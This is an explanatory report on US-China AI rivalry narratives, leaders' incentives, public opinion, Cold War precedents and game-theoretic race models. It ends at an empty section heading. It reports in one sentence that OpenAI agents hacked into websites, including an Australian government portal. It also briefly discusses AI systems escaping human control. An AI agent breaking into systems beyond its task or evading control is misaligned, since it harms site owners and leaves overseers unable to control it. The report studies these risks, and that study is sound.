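# Rivalry, fear and the politics of advanced AI: how leaders' incentives shape public and international responses

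## The question, the actors and the kinds of evidence

Political leaders and technology companies often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between nations, above all the United States and China. Researchers in political science, economics and history study why leaders talk this way, whether it changes what the public believes and what governments do, and how it affects international cooperation on AI safety.

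In one week of November 2026, the US government treated China as a rival in AI and also announced plans to work with it. On Monday the 16th it tightened its export controls to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries, as Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. The rule took effect on Thursday the 19th, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That day President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In a speech the same day, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as A News reported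 in *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). On Friday, back at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him saying at the same press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's name for AI, which is short for "super intelligence".

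### The causal chain

One account links such events in five steps. Leaders have incentives to warn of a rival, since a warning may bring votes, money or freedom to act. They tell a story in which the nation must win. The public grows more afraid of the rival, or less willing to accept limits at home. These attitudes shape policy. The policy then makes cooperation with the rival harder, or occasionally easier, because a leader known for toughness can sometimes sign an agreement that a softer leader could not.

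Each link can fail. Leaders' incentives do not always favour hostility. After his party's losses in the November elections, Trump stood to gain at home from a farm-trade deal with China, as the consultant George Chen remarked in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The public may accept only part of the story. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll that found Americans split over whether the country should slow AI down at the risk of falling behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Policy can also change without public influence. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)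 traces that decision to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. And a hostile policy does not always stop talks, as the Shenzhen meeting shows.

The public may also influence the leader. Trump announced his guardrails shortly after elections in which, according to KJZZ, voters of both parties showed opposition to unchecked data center construction. This timing fits a president who follows the voters, but it fits other accounts equally well. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, for example, told Global Times that the elections had left Trump's basic approach to China unchanged. An outside event, such as a serious AI accident, may also move voters and leaders at the same time without either persuading the other.

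Leaders' incentives alone cannot show whether a rivalry is real. A leader may benefit from a warning that is also true, and China's army seeks to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to the analyst Kitsch Liao in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. People who play the rivalry down can have interests too. Nvidia earns money when Washington allows sales to China, and Chinese state media have reason to blame friction on American controls. It would be a mistake to discount hawks' claims because of who gains from them while taking doves' claims at face value.

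### The actors

Several parts of the US government shape its AI policy, and they sometimes disagree. The president sets the government's public position. The Commerce Department writes the export rules and licenses chip sales. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favored selling chips to China, while the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is more hawkish. KJZZ reported that Trump has acknowledged both views. Congress passes federal laws, and members of both parties want to write tighter chip controls into the annual defense bill. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. States also pass their own AI laws, and Congress has not decided whether to override them.

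Xi and the Communist Party face no competitive national elections, so a causal explanation that depends on voters fits the United States far better than China. Public opinion can still matter to an unelected government, but outsiders find it harder to measure. Much of what foreigners learn about Xi's position comes from state media such as the Xinhua news agency, which publish the version the government wants people to see.

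The main American frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their chiefs and Nvidia's Huang signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 that relies largely on auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Several of the chiefs also warn the public about their own product. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The companies' interests diverge over China because a Chinese laboratory competes with OpenAI but is a potential customer for Nvidia.

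Campaign groups have different aims. Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in late 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. Bond and McDaniel (2026) reported in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that supporters and opponents of AI were already putting tens of millions of dollars into the congressional races by June. These efforts are aimed at voters, who went to the polls in November.

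### What "AI risk" covers

A voter who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may have any of several things in mind.

The most familiar danger of AI is job loss, when employers replace staff with software or pay less for work that software can do. A second is misuse, when people use AI to cause harm deliberately. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) gives the examples of hacking infrastructure and making bioweapons, and governments can misuse AI for mass surveillance. A third danger is war. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will rely on a machine's recommendation, and that its errors will kill people repeatedly before anyone sets limits. A fourth is the loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likened trying to build superintelligence to playing Russian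 roulette. A small version of this problem made the news in 2026, when OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

Rivalry affects each of these risks differently. A government can retrain workers regardless of what Beijing does. Each country's protection against misuse depends partly on the other's safeguards, because a terrorist can use a model from either. Rivalry is itself much of the danger of war. A system that escapes control threatens everyone, whoever built it, and fear of losing a race may tempt its builders to skimp on testing. Many politicians would add that losing the race is itself an AI risk, though only for the losing side.

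Leaders can use the same words and still disagree about what they mean, most clearly with "human control". Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Xi's call to keep AI under human control appears to cover much more than military decisions. Someone who fears runaway systems could therefore be reassured by news of an agreement on "human control" that applies only to military use.

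American domestic politics has the same difficulty. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of those aims, as AP lists them, concerns loss of control over AI, the subject of the bills to ban superintelligence. Polls can also combine different concerns. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that "AI and data centers" weighed heavily on their choice, a figure that includes both people who fear rogue machines and people who dislike the noise and the power bills.

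### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry narrative | An account of AI as a contest between nations that one's own side must win | Trump's remark that whoever wins SI wins. |
| Threat inflation | Presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the available evidence supports | An official whose analysts think a rival might catch up within five years tells voters that it will do so next year. |
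| Securitization | Presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified | A minister calls foreign AI a threat to the nation's existence and asks parliament to skip its usual review of a spending bill. |
| Security dilemma | A situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind | Washington restricts chips to protect itself, and Beijing, feeling exposed, speeds up its military AI. |
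| Elite cue | A signal from a party or leader that tells supporters what position to take | A Republican with no view on AI treaties hears Trump reject "globalist regulation" and turns against them. |
| Framing | Presenting the same issue with different aspects stressed, which can change how people judge it | One pollster asks about "making AI safe", another about "slowing American AI". |
| Salience | How much weight an issue has for people when they vote or judge a government | A voter wants strict AI rules but chooses a candidate on the price of groceries. |
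| Survey experiment | A survey in which randomly chosen groups see different texts, so that differences in their answers can be attributed to the texts | Half the respondents read about Chinese AI progress before they answer a question on regulation. |
| Conjoint experiment | A survey experiment in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters | Respondents pick between two AI treaties that differ in cost, inspections and whether China signs. |
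| Enmity | In race models, how much worse a competitor finds a rival's safe victory than its own | A company with zero enmity is equally content if a competitor builds safe AI first. |
| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks; since September 2026 the US government also uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general | A machine that outdid the best scientists, generals and lawyers at their own work would qualify. |
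| Preemption | A federal law or order that overrides state laws, here state laws on AI | Congress sets one national rule for reporting AI accidents and voids a state's stricter one. |
| Super PAC | A US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates | A committee with money from technology investors buys advertisements against a candidate who favors AI regulation. |

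Calling a claim threat inflation accuses the speaker of going beyond the evidence available at the time, and the accusation stands even if the danger later turns out to be real. Calling it securitization does not imply that the speaker exaggerated, and the threat need not be foreign. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants the country to treat AI development as a national emergency, which is a securitizing move against the technology itself.

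"Superintelligence" needs particular care because the word now has two meanings. Scientists have long used it for machines that surpass people at every mental task, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump's order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and defined the new term as covering the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The difference affects what Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence would cover. His bill would forbid something nobody has yet built if the word is used as scientists use it, but under the government's definition it would also ban existing AI, including the assistant on the government's own website.

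### What each kind of evidence can establish

The most abstract evidence comes from formal models. An economist writes down what two competitors want, what each knows about the other and what each gains by cutting corners on safety, then works out how rational players would act. The conclusion is certain within the model, which makes it useful against sweeping claims, such as the claim that nobody would race towards a disaster that nobody wants. But the mathematics cannot establish whether Washington and Beijing resemble the two players. Laboratory games use real people as the players, usually with small sums at stake and no responsibility for a country.

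Researchers can learn from documents who called AI a race, when, and before which audience, but motive is harder to establish. To show that a leader inflated a threat, a historian must compare the public claim with the private estimate, and governments tend to release such papers decades late. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Anyone can compare that claim with the published scores of American and Chinese models, but what his intelligence agencies had told him is not public.

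A diplomatic chronology establishes the order of events, which rules out some explanations because a cause cannot come after its effect. It is weak evidence of what might have happened instead. The chip rule of 16 November did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting three days later, but it may have prevented a fuller agreement. We would have to see the same week without the rule to know.

Polls record how people answer a particular question at a particular time. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", but that figure does not show what they would give up to slow it or whether they would change their vote over it. A single poll also cannot show whether a leader's words produced an opinion, because the people who listen to him most may already have agreed with him.

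Randomized experiments deal with that last problem. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 1,000 people into two equal groups, shows one group a warning about China, and finds 55% support for faster AI development in that group and 49% in the other. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the warning, so the six-point difference estimates the warning's effect. But with 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about six points either way, so this result would be consistent with no effect. A larger sample would shrink that margin, but the setting would still be artificial. Participants read one message, with no opponent to answer it, and give their opinion minutes later, whereas outside the experiment people hear rival messages for months.

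An election has real consequences because the winners write the laws, but the result doesn't show why people voted as they did. Five days before the vote of 3 November 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. A voter could take that as a reason to fear China, distrust AI companies or punish the administration that had approved the chip sales, and the ballot would look the same in each case. Pollsters ask voters for their reasons in exit polls, but people are not always good judges of what influenced their vote.

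## Why leaders gain from warning of a rival: political theory and two Cold War cases

A warning about a foreign rival helps a leader only if listeners care which side is ahead. Psychologists have found that it takes very little to make people care about this.

### Groups and threats

Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, told schoolboys aged 14 and 15 that he had sorted them into two groups by their taste in paintings, though he had assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two boys whose names he did not know, one from each group. In one task the choices ranged from 7 points for the member of his own group and 1 for the outsider, through 13 for each, to 19 and 25. The last pair gave both recipients the most, but many boys chose a different one, giving up points for their own group to keep it ahead.

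People can favor their own side without being hostile to outsiders, and later experimenters found them much less willing to harm outsiders than to give them a smaller share. In their integrated threat theory of 2000, Walter and Cookie Stephan tried to explain what makes people hostile. People may see outsiders as a realistic threat, to their safety, wealth or power, or as a symbolic one, to their values and way of life. Anxiety about dealing with outsiders and negative stereotypes add to the hostility. An American politician who warns that Chinese AI will strengthen China's army and spread censorship is appealing to both kinds of threat.

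If these psychologists are right, a leader who wants support for faster AI development will do better by naming China than by praising innovation, and some voters will accept a worse outcome for everyone as long as their country stays ahead. It would count against them if people who heard about Chinese progress became no more hostile and no more willing to take risks. It would also count against them if a warning about British AI worked as well as one about Chinese AI, since that would suggest people simply like to win.

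### Making AI a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually someone with authority, makes a "securitizing move" by calling a threat a matter of survival and asking for exceptional measures. The move succeeds when the audience accepts the claim and tolerates the measures. It is more likely to succeed if the speaker has standing and the threat resembles dangers people already know.

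So we should expect a leader who describes the AI race as a fight for survival to be asking for something, perhaps money, secrecy or an exemption from the usual rules. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a request in 2024 when it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this as one sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. But they also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it were convinced that the nation's survival depends on staying ahead.

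That conduct does not refute the theory, because its supporters can describe it as a move that failed. The theory would be harder to defend if leaders regularly won exceptional powers over AI without claiming that survival was at stake, or if such claims made no difference to what legislatures granted. In practice, the theory is better at describing how an issue becomes a security matter than at predicting which issues will become one.

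### Bargaining abroad and at home

A president who warns voters about China may later have to persuade them to accept an agreement with it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader in international negotiations as playing at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. Any deal needs approval at both. Putnam called the set of agreements that a country's domestic players would approve its "win-set", and two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

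Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many times a year American inspectors may visit Chinese data centers. Congress would approve any treaty with at least 20 visits, and Beijing would accept up to 50, so any number from 20 to 50 could pass. If hawks in Congress raise the minimum to 40, the American negotiator can truthfully say that he cannot accept fewer, and he gets a better deal, but if they raise it to 60, no deal is possible because Beijing won't accept more than 50.

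This gives a leader a reason to stir up the public at home before talks begin. Putnam's example was talk of a "missile gap". He warned that such tactics may irreversibly change public attitudes and make a later compromise harder to ratify. The size of the win-set also depends on what people think will happen without an agreement. Voters who fear AI itself have more reason to accept an imperfect treaty than voters who believe their country is comfortably winning the AI race, who lose little by refusing one.

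On many security questions, domestic opinion simply ranges from hawks to doves, since nobody at home complains that a treaty disarms the enemy too much. A leader may have more room where opinion divides in several directions. Putnam gave the example of two possible agreements, A and B. If 45% of the players would accept only A, another 45% only B, and the remaining 10% either, both agreements can win a 55% majority. If 90% would accept only A, B cannot win a majority. American opinion on AI may be closer to the divided case, since chip makers want sales to China, safety campaigners want limits on development, and many security officials distrust both.

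Leaders can also use outside pressure to pursue aims of their own. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, let other governments "push" him into public spending that he privately wanted but could hardly have got past opponents at home. A president who wants lighter regulation for reasons unrelated to China could use Chinese competition in the same way.

Putnam's account implies that leaders will talk tough before AI negotiations and face trouble at home if they then compromise. The account would be less convincing if presidents who had spent years warning about China could sign AI agreements as easily as those who had not. It also applies to Beijing, because ratification need not be democratic. In Japan in 1930, for example, the military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. But an entrenched dictatorship finds it harder to claim credibly that domestic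 opposition limits what it can concede.

### The price of backing down

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At any point either one can start a war, give in or raise the stakes further. Giving in brings "audience costs", a penalty imposed by the leader's own public, and the penalty grows the longer the confrontation lasts.

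In an invented example, a president thinks that conceding a dispute would do 6 units of harm and fighting would do 10, so he prefers to concede. He then makes a public threat, and voters would punish him for retreating from it, which he counts as 5 more units of harm. Conceding now totals 11, so he prefers to fight. A rival who understands this has a reason to give way. But if both leaders make such threats before either learns how determined the other is, they may fight over something that neither thought worth a war.

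Fearon's model describes military crises, and he did not apply it to an AI race. But a president who vows never to slow American AI for the sake of a foreign deal may make it politically harder to do so later. If so, we should see voters punish the president for breaking the vow, including voters who like the new policy.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for this punishment in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and voters cared more about the policy than about consistency. Audience costs appeared only where the public was already hawkish. Trump's conduct in November 2026 fits their account, since his rejection of "globalist regulation" was vague enough to allow the joint guardrails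 he announced a day later.

Some statistical work still supports Fearon's idea. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, found that the size of audience costs depends partly on two countries' history of rivalry. They also calculated that larger costs would make the world more peaceful overall by discouraging opponents from starting disputes.

### Who follows the leader

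John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), treated much of public opinion as coming from leaders. A message can change someone's mind only if the person receives it and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they also know which party a message comes from and reject those from the other side. People who ignore politics would accept almost any message but receive few.

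The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore the chance that they hear it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they hear it. To use invented figures again, a close follower of politics might have a 90% chance of hearing a warning from the other party and a 20% chance of accepting it, which gives an 18% chance of a change. For someone who pays moderate attention, the chances might be 60% and 50%, which gives 30%. For someone who pays almost none, they might be 10% and 80%, which gives 8%, so people who pay moderate attention are the most likely to change their minds.

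Zaller also expected that when leaders of both parties support a policy, the most attentive citizens support it most, and that when the leaders divide, attentive citizens divide with them, as Americans did in the later years of the Vietnam War. On AI, this would mean that Americans broadly agree about the Chinese threat for as long as both parties warn of it, and increasingly split over regulation if the parties take different sides. If opinion moved before the leaders did, or against them, that would be evidence for a different account. Voters of both parties opposed data centers in 2026, which may be an example. Zaller worked mainly from surveys, and later researchers have tested party cues in experiments.

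### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket that October. In December, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet missile program had "an extremely high priority" (quoted in CIA 1975). They did not know how many missiles the Soviets would build. Estimates varied enormously, and nearly all were far too high.

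| Who estimated | When | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 1959 | As many as 1,500 by 1963, against 130 American ones |
| Air Force intelligence | November 1959 | 250 by mid-1961, of which 185 on launchers; 800 by mid-1963 |
| US intelligence agencies | Early 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers in mid-1961 |
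| US intelligence agencies | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in existence |

The actual number was four, even counting prototypes in temporary use, according to Military Wiki. The early 1960 forecast was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

The evidence on the official forecasts points mostly to honest error rather than threat inflation. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency is judging its own work, but the documents support it to some extent. In one estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the analysts described their figures for later years as "highly tentative" and added that Soviet plans beyond 1961 would depend substantially on the forces that the United States itself built. They were describing the security dilemma in a secret forecast while politicians were publicly demanding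 more missiles.

Alsop went well beyond that evidence. He attributed his figure of 1,500 missiles to classified intelligence, but State Department records show that in early 1960 every member of the board that approved the official estimates thought the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's case is less clear. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Air Force intelligence chief James Walsh estimated in November 1959 that the Soviets would have 185 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, within the range that the other agencies soon adopted. The Air Force stood to gain a larger budget from a Soviet missile threat, but that does not show that its estimate was dishonest.

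A weak rival may want the other side's hawks to believe that it is strong, and the Soviets helped to exaggerate their own strength. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By September 1961 American analysts had concluded that Soviet propaganda "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", according to the State Department text of their estimate.

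In a Senate speech on 14 August 1958, while seeking re-election, John F. Kennedy said the country could afford "the steps necessary to close the missile gap", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, made the same charge. Both men sought the Democratic nomination for president in 1960, and Kennedy later used the issue against Vice President Richard Nixon. President Dwight Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap because U-2 spy planes had found few Soviet missiles. But he would not reveal what the planes had photographed, and they had not covered the whole Soviet Union, so hawks could say the missiles were elsewhere. Kennedy won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points, a margin so small that almost any issue might have decided the election, and nobody can show that the missile gap did.

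In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House quickly denied that he had reached a conclusion. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. Intelligence estimates did not support McNamara's statement until September. New evidence had included the first definite identification of Soviet ICBM sites, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The buildup continued anyway, and the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Former officials later recalled that the number depended heavily on what Congress and the Air Force would accept.

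Putnam's warning about irreversible attitudes fits this sequence well, but the theory of audience costs does not, because Kennedy suffered little political damage for having campaigned on a gap that did not exist. The leaders did not create the fear alone. In a draft briefing paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA blamed the Soviet advances of 1957 for their effect on analysts, politicians and the public. This explanation suited the CIA, whose forecasts had been wrong, but the launch of Sputnik did make the later claims believable.

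### Reagan's change of course, 1983 to 1987

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced research into a shield against its missiles. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

The popular movement to freeze both countries' nuclear arsenals peaked before the change began. Voters in eight of the nine states that held referendums in November 1982 approved a freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May. Reagan opposed a freeze, including in his "evil empire" speech, and the Senate voted it down. In 1984 he carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. The movement therefore did not force Reagan to accept its policy, but it gave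 him good reason to sound less warlike as he sought re-election.

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys towns in Kansas and Missouri. Polls found little change in their views on arms policy. Reagan had seen the film in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". But in the same entry he concluded that the country needed a strong deterrent, as he had already believed.

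Earlier that November, NATO forces had rehearsed nuclear launch procedures in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet forces went on higher alert, and historians still disagree about whether Moscow seriously feared an attack. Reagan wrote later that month that the Soviets seemed so afraid of being attacked that Washington should tell them it did not intend to attack. On 16 January 1984 he gave a speech about the two peoples' common interest in peace. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues from this timing that the scares of late 1983 changed his policy more than a year before Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

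The dates rule out Gorbachev as the cause of the speech, but they are weaker evidence that Able Archer prompted it. Much of the intelligence on Soviet alarm reached Washington only later in 1984, and the coming election could also explain the speech. Reagan had also proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, so part of the "reversal" was an earlier offer repeated in a new tone.

But Reagan needed a partner for a treaty, and in 1984 he did not have one. Gorbachev later agreed to intrusive inspections and to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, and in 1987 he stopped making a deal on these missiles conditional on limits to Reagan's shield. By then, Putnam noted, European publics were more willing than their leaders to accept Gorbachev's proposals. On this evidence Gorbachev did the most to make the treaty possible, while the fears of 1983 probably made Reagan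 more willing to seek one. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and Reagan's long record as a hawk surely helped. When a reporter in Moscow asked him about the "evil empire", he replied that he had been talking about "another time, another era". Few voters seem to have held his change of position against him.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the weapon

Americans were afraid of nuclear missiles in both cases. In 1960 they feared that the Soviets had more of them, and the obvious remedy was to build more. *The Day After* leaves it unclear who fired first, and viewers who came to fear nuclear war itself had no reason to think that a larger American arsenal would protect them. Fear of a rival tends to feed a race because it makes falling behind look like the main danger, while fear of a weapon gives both sides something to avoid together. Rendall and colleagues point out that during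 the Cold War the United States even told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident.

A leader who says "whoever wins AI, wins" encourages fear of a rival, and one who warns that nobody may be able to control the technology encourages fear of the technology itself. Many people feel both fears, so it matters which is stronger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if lagging behind seemed unacceptable, and compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Formal race models represent a similar attitude as "enmity".

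Fear of the technology does not always lead to restraint, though. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because superintelligence is dangerous, and a lead over China would give it time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he took for granted that Washington would use the lead this way and that Beijing would not attack first. Fear of nuclear weapons did not lead to their abolition either. Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, calls long-run reliance on them a recipe for catastrophe. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post introducing that paper, he says nuclear weapons survived partly because people disagreed from the start about whether the weapons threatened humanity at all.

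### When the warning is right

A year after the missile gap proved false, Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator from New York, correctly warned of Soviet missiles in Cuba. He told the Senate on 10 October 1962 that the Soviets were building launch sites there for missiles that could reach far into the United States. He had an obvious motive, because midterm elections were four weeks away and the warning embarrassed a Democratic president. US intelligence analysts had judged in September that such a deployment was unlikely, but a U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October. It would have been a mistake to dismiss Keating's warning because of the missile gap or because he stood to gain.

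Photographs settled that dispute in four days. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues write, and tests of what AI systems can do are often imprecise. Satellites can find a large data center but not the programs running inside it. A model is also easier to copy than a missile, and better algorithms may eventually let developers use ordinary hardware. AI is easier to observe in one respect, because outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, whereas no American could test a Soviet ICBM in 1960. But outsiders cannot test the models that companies and armies keep to themselves, so a hawk can always say that the real strength lies where nobody has looked, as the Air Force general Curtis LeMay did of the missing missiles.

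A small lead may also matter more in AI. In 1961, even the tiny Soviet missile force gravely threatened some American cities, so a country could deter an attack with fewer missiles than its enemy. Some writers believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, in which case being a year behind might be disastrous. Fearon, who devised the theory of audience costs, doubts this and argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If the first country could dominate the rest, a warning about China could deserve attention even with much weaker evidence than there was for the missile gap. If China's leaders believed the same thing, they would have a reason to start the race that Americans had warned of. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet.

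## Models and laboratory games of an AI race

Two countries can end up in a dangerous race even if neither wants a disaster. To study how this happens, researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum called the capability range. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

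Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

The capability range determines how much being reckless improves a team's chance of winning. If the range is 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score, which will rarely change the winner. If the range is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping precautions that the strongest keeps.

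If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, nothing distinguishes the teams, so they all choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI.

Suppose there are two teams, with a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, and one considers lowering its safety level by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01 divided by the range, from 50% to 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity, because who wins matters only if the AI doesn't cause a disaster. The expected gain is therefore 0.01 times the safety level. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so the expected loss is 0.005. The gain and loss are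 equal when the safety level is 0.5. Above that level a team gains by reducing safety, and below it a team gains by adding precautions, so both settle at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The same reasoning gives a general formula:

safety = capability range ÷ (number of teams × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

In the example, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams' enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

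This is the clearest theoretical reason to worry about rivalry narratives. Suppose developers think a rival's safe victory would be half as bad as a disaster, and politicians on both sides persuade them that it would be just as bad. In the model, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 50%, although the technology is the same. The size of that increase depends on the numbers chosen for the example. The model also takes enmity as given, so it cannot be used to judge whether enmity is justified. A country that would suffer terribly under a victorious rival may be right to accept some risk of disaster to prevent that victory.

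### When it is dangerous to know who is ahead

In this model, countries are safest when they know nothing, although one might expect them to behave more sensibly if they knew more about each other. The percentages below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams.

| Capability range | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
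|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, because it would probably lose otherwise. Strong teams are more careful, but not by enough to offset this. With a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, the strongest possible team chooses a safety of 0.5, the same as a team that knows nothing, and every weaker team chooses less.

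When both teams know both capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between them, and a close race is extremely dangerous. The gap limits how careful the leader can be, because if it slows down too much, the other team will find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. The leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity. A leader who is ahead by 0.1 and faces an enmity of 0.5 has a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5, it can be completely safe.

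Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and that trust lowers enmity, so their result does not imply that governments should hide what their AI can do. They also suggest merging projects or sharing discoveries to reduce the danger. The result also depends on their assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

### What changes in later models

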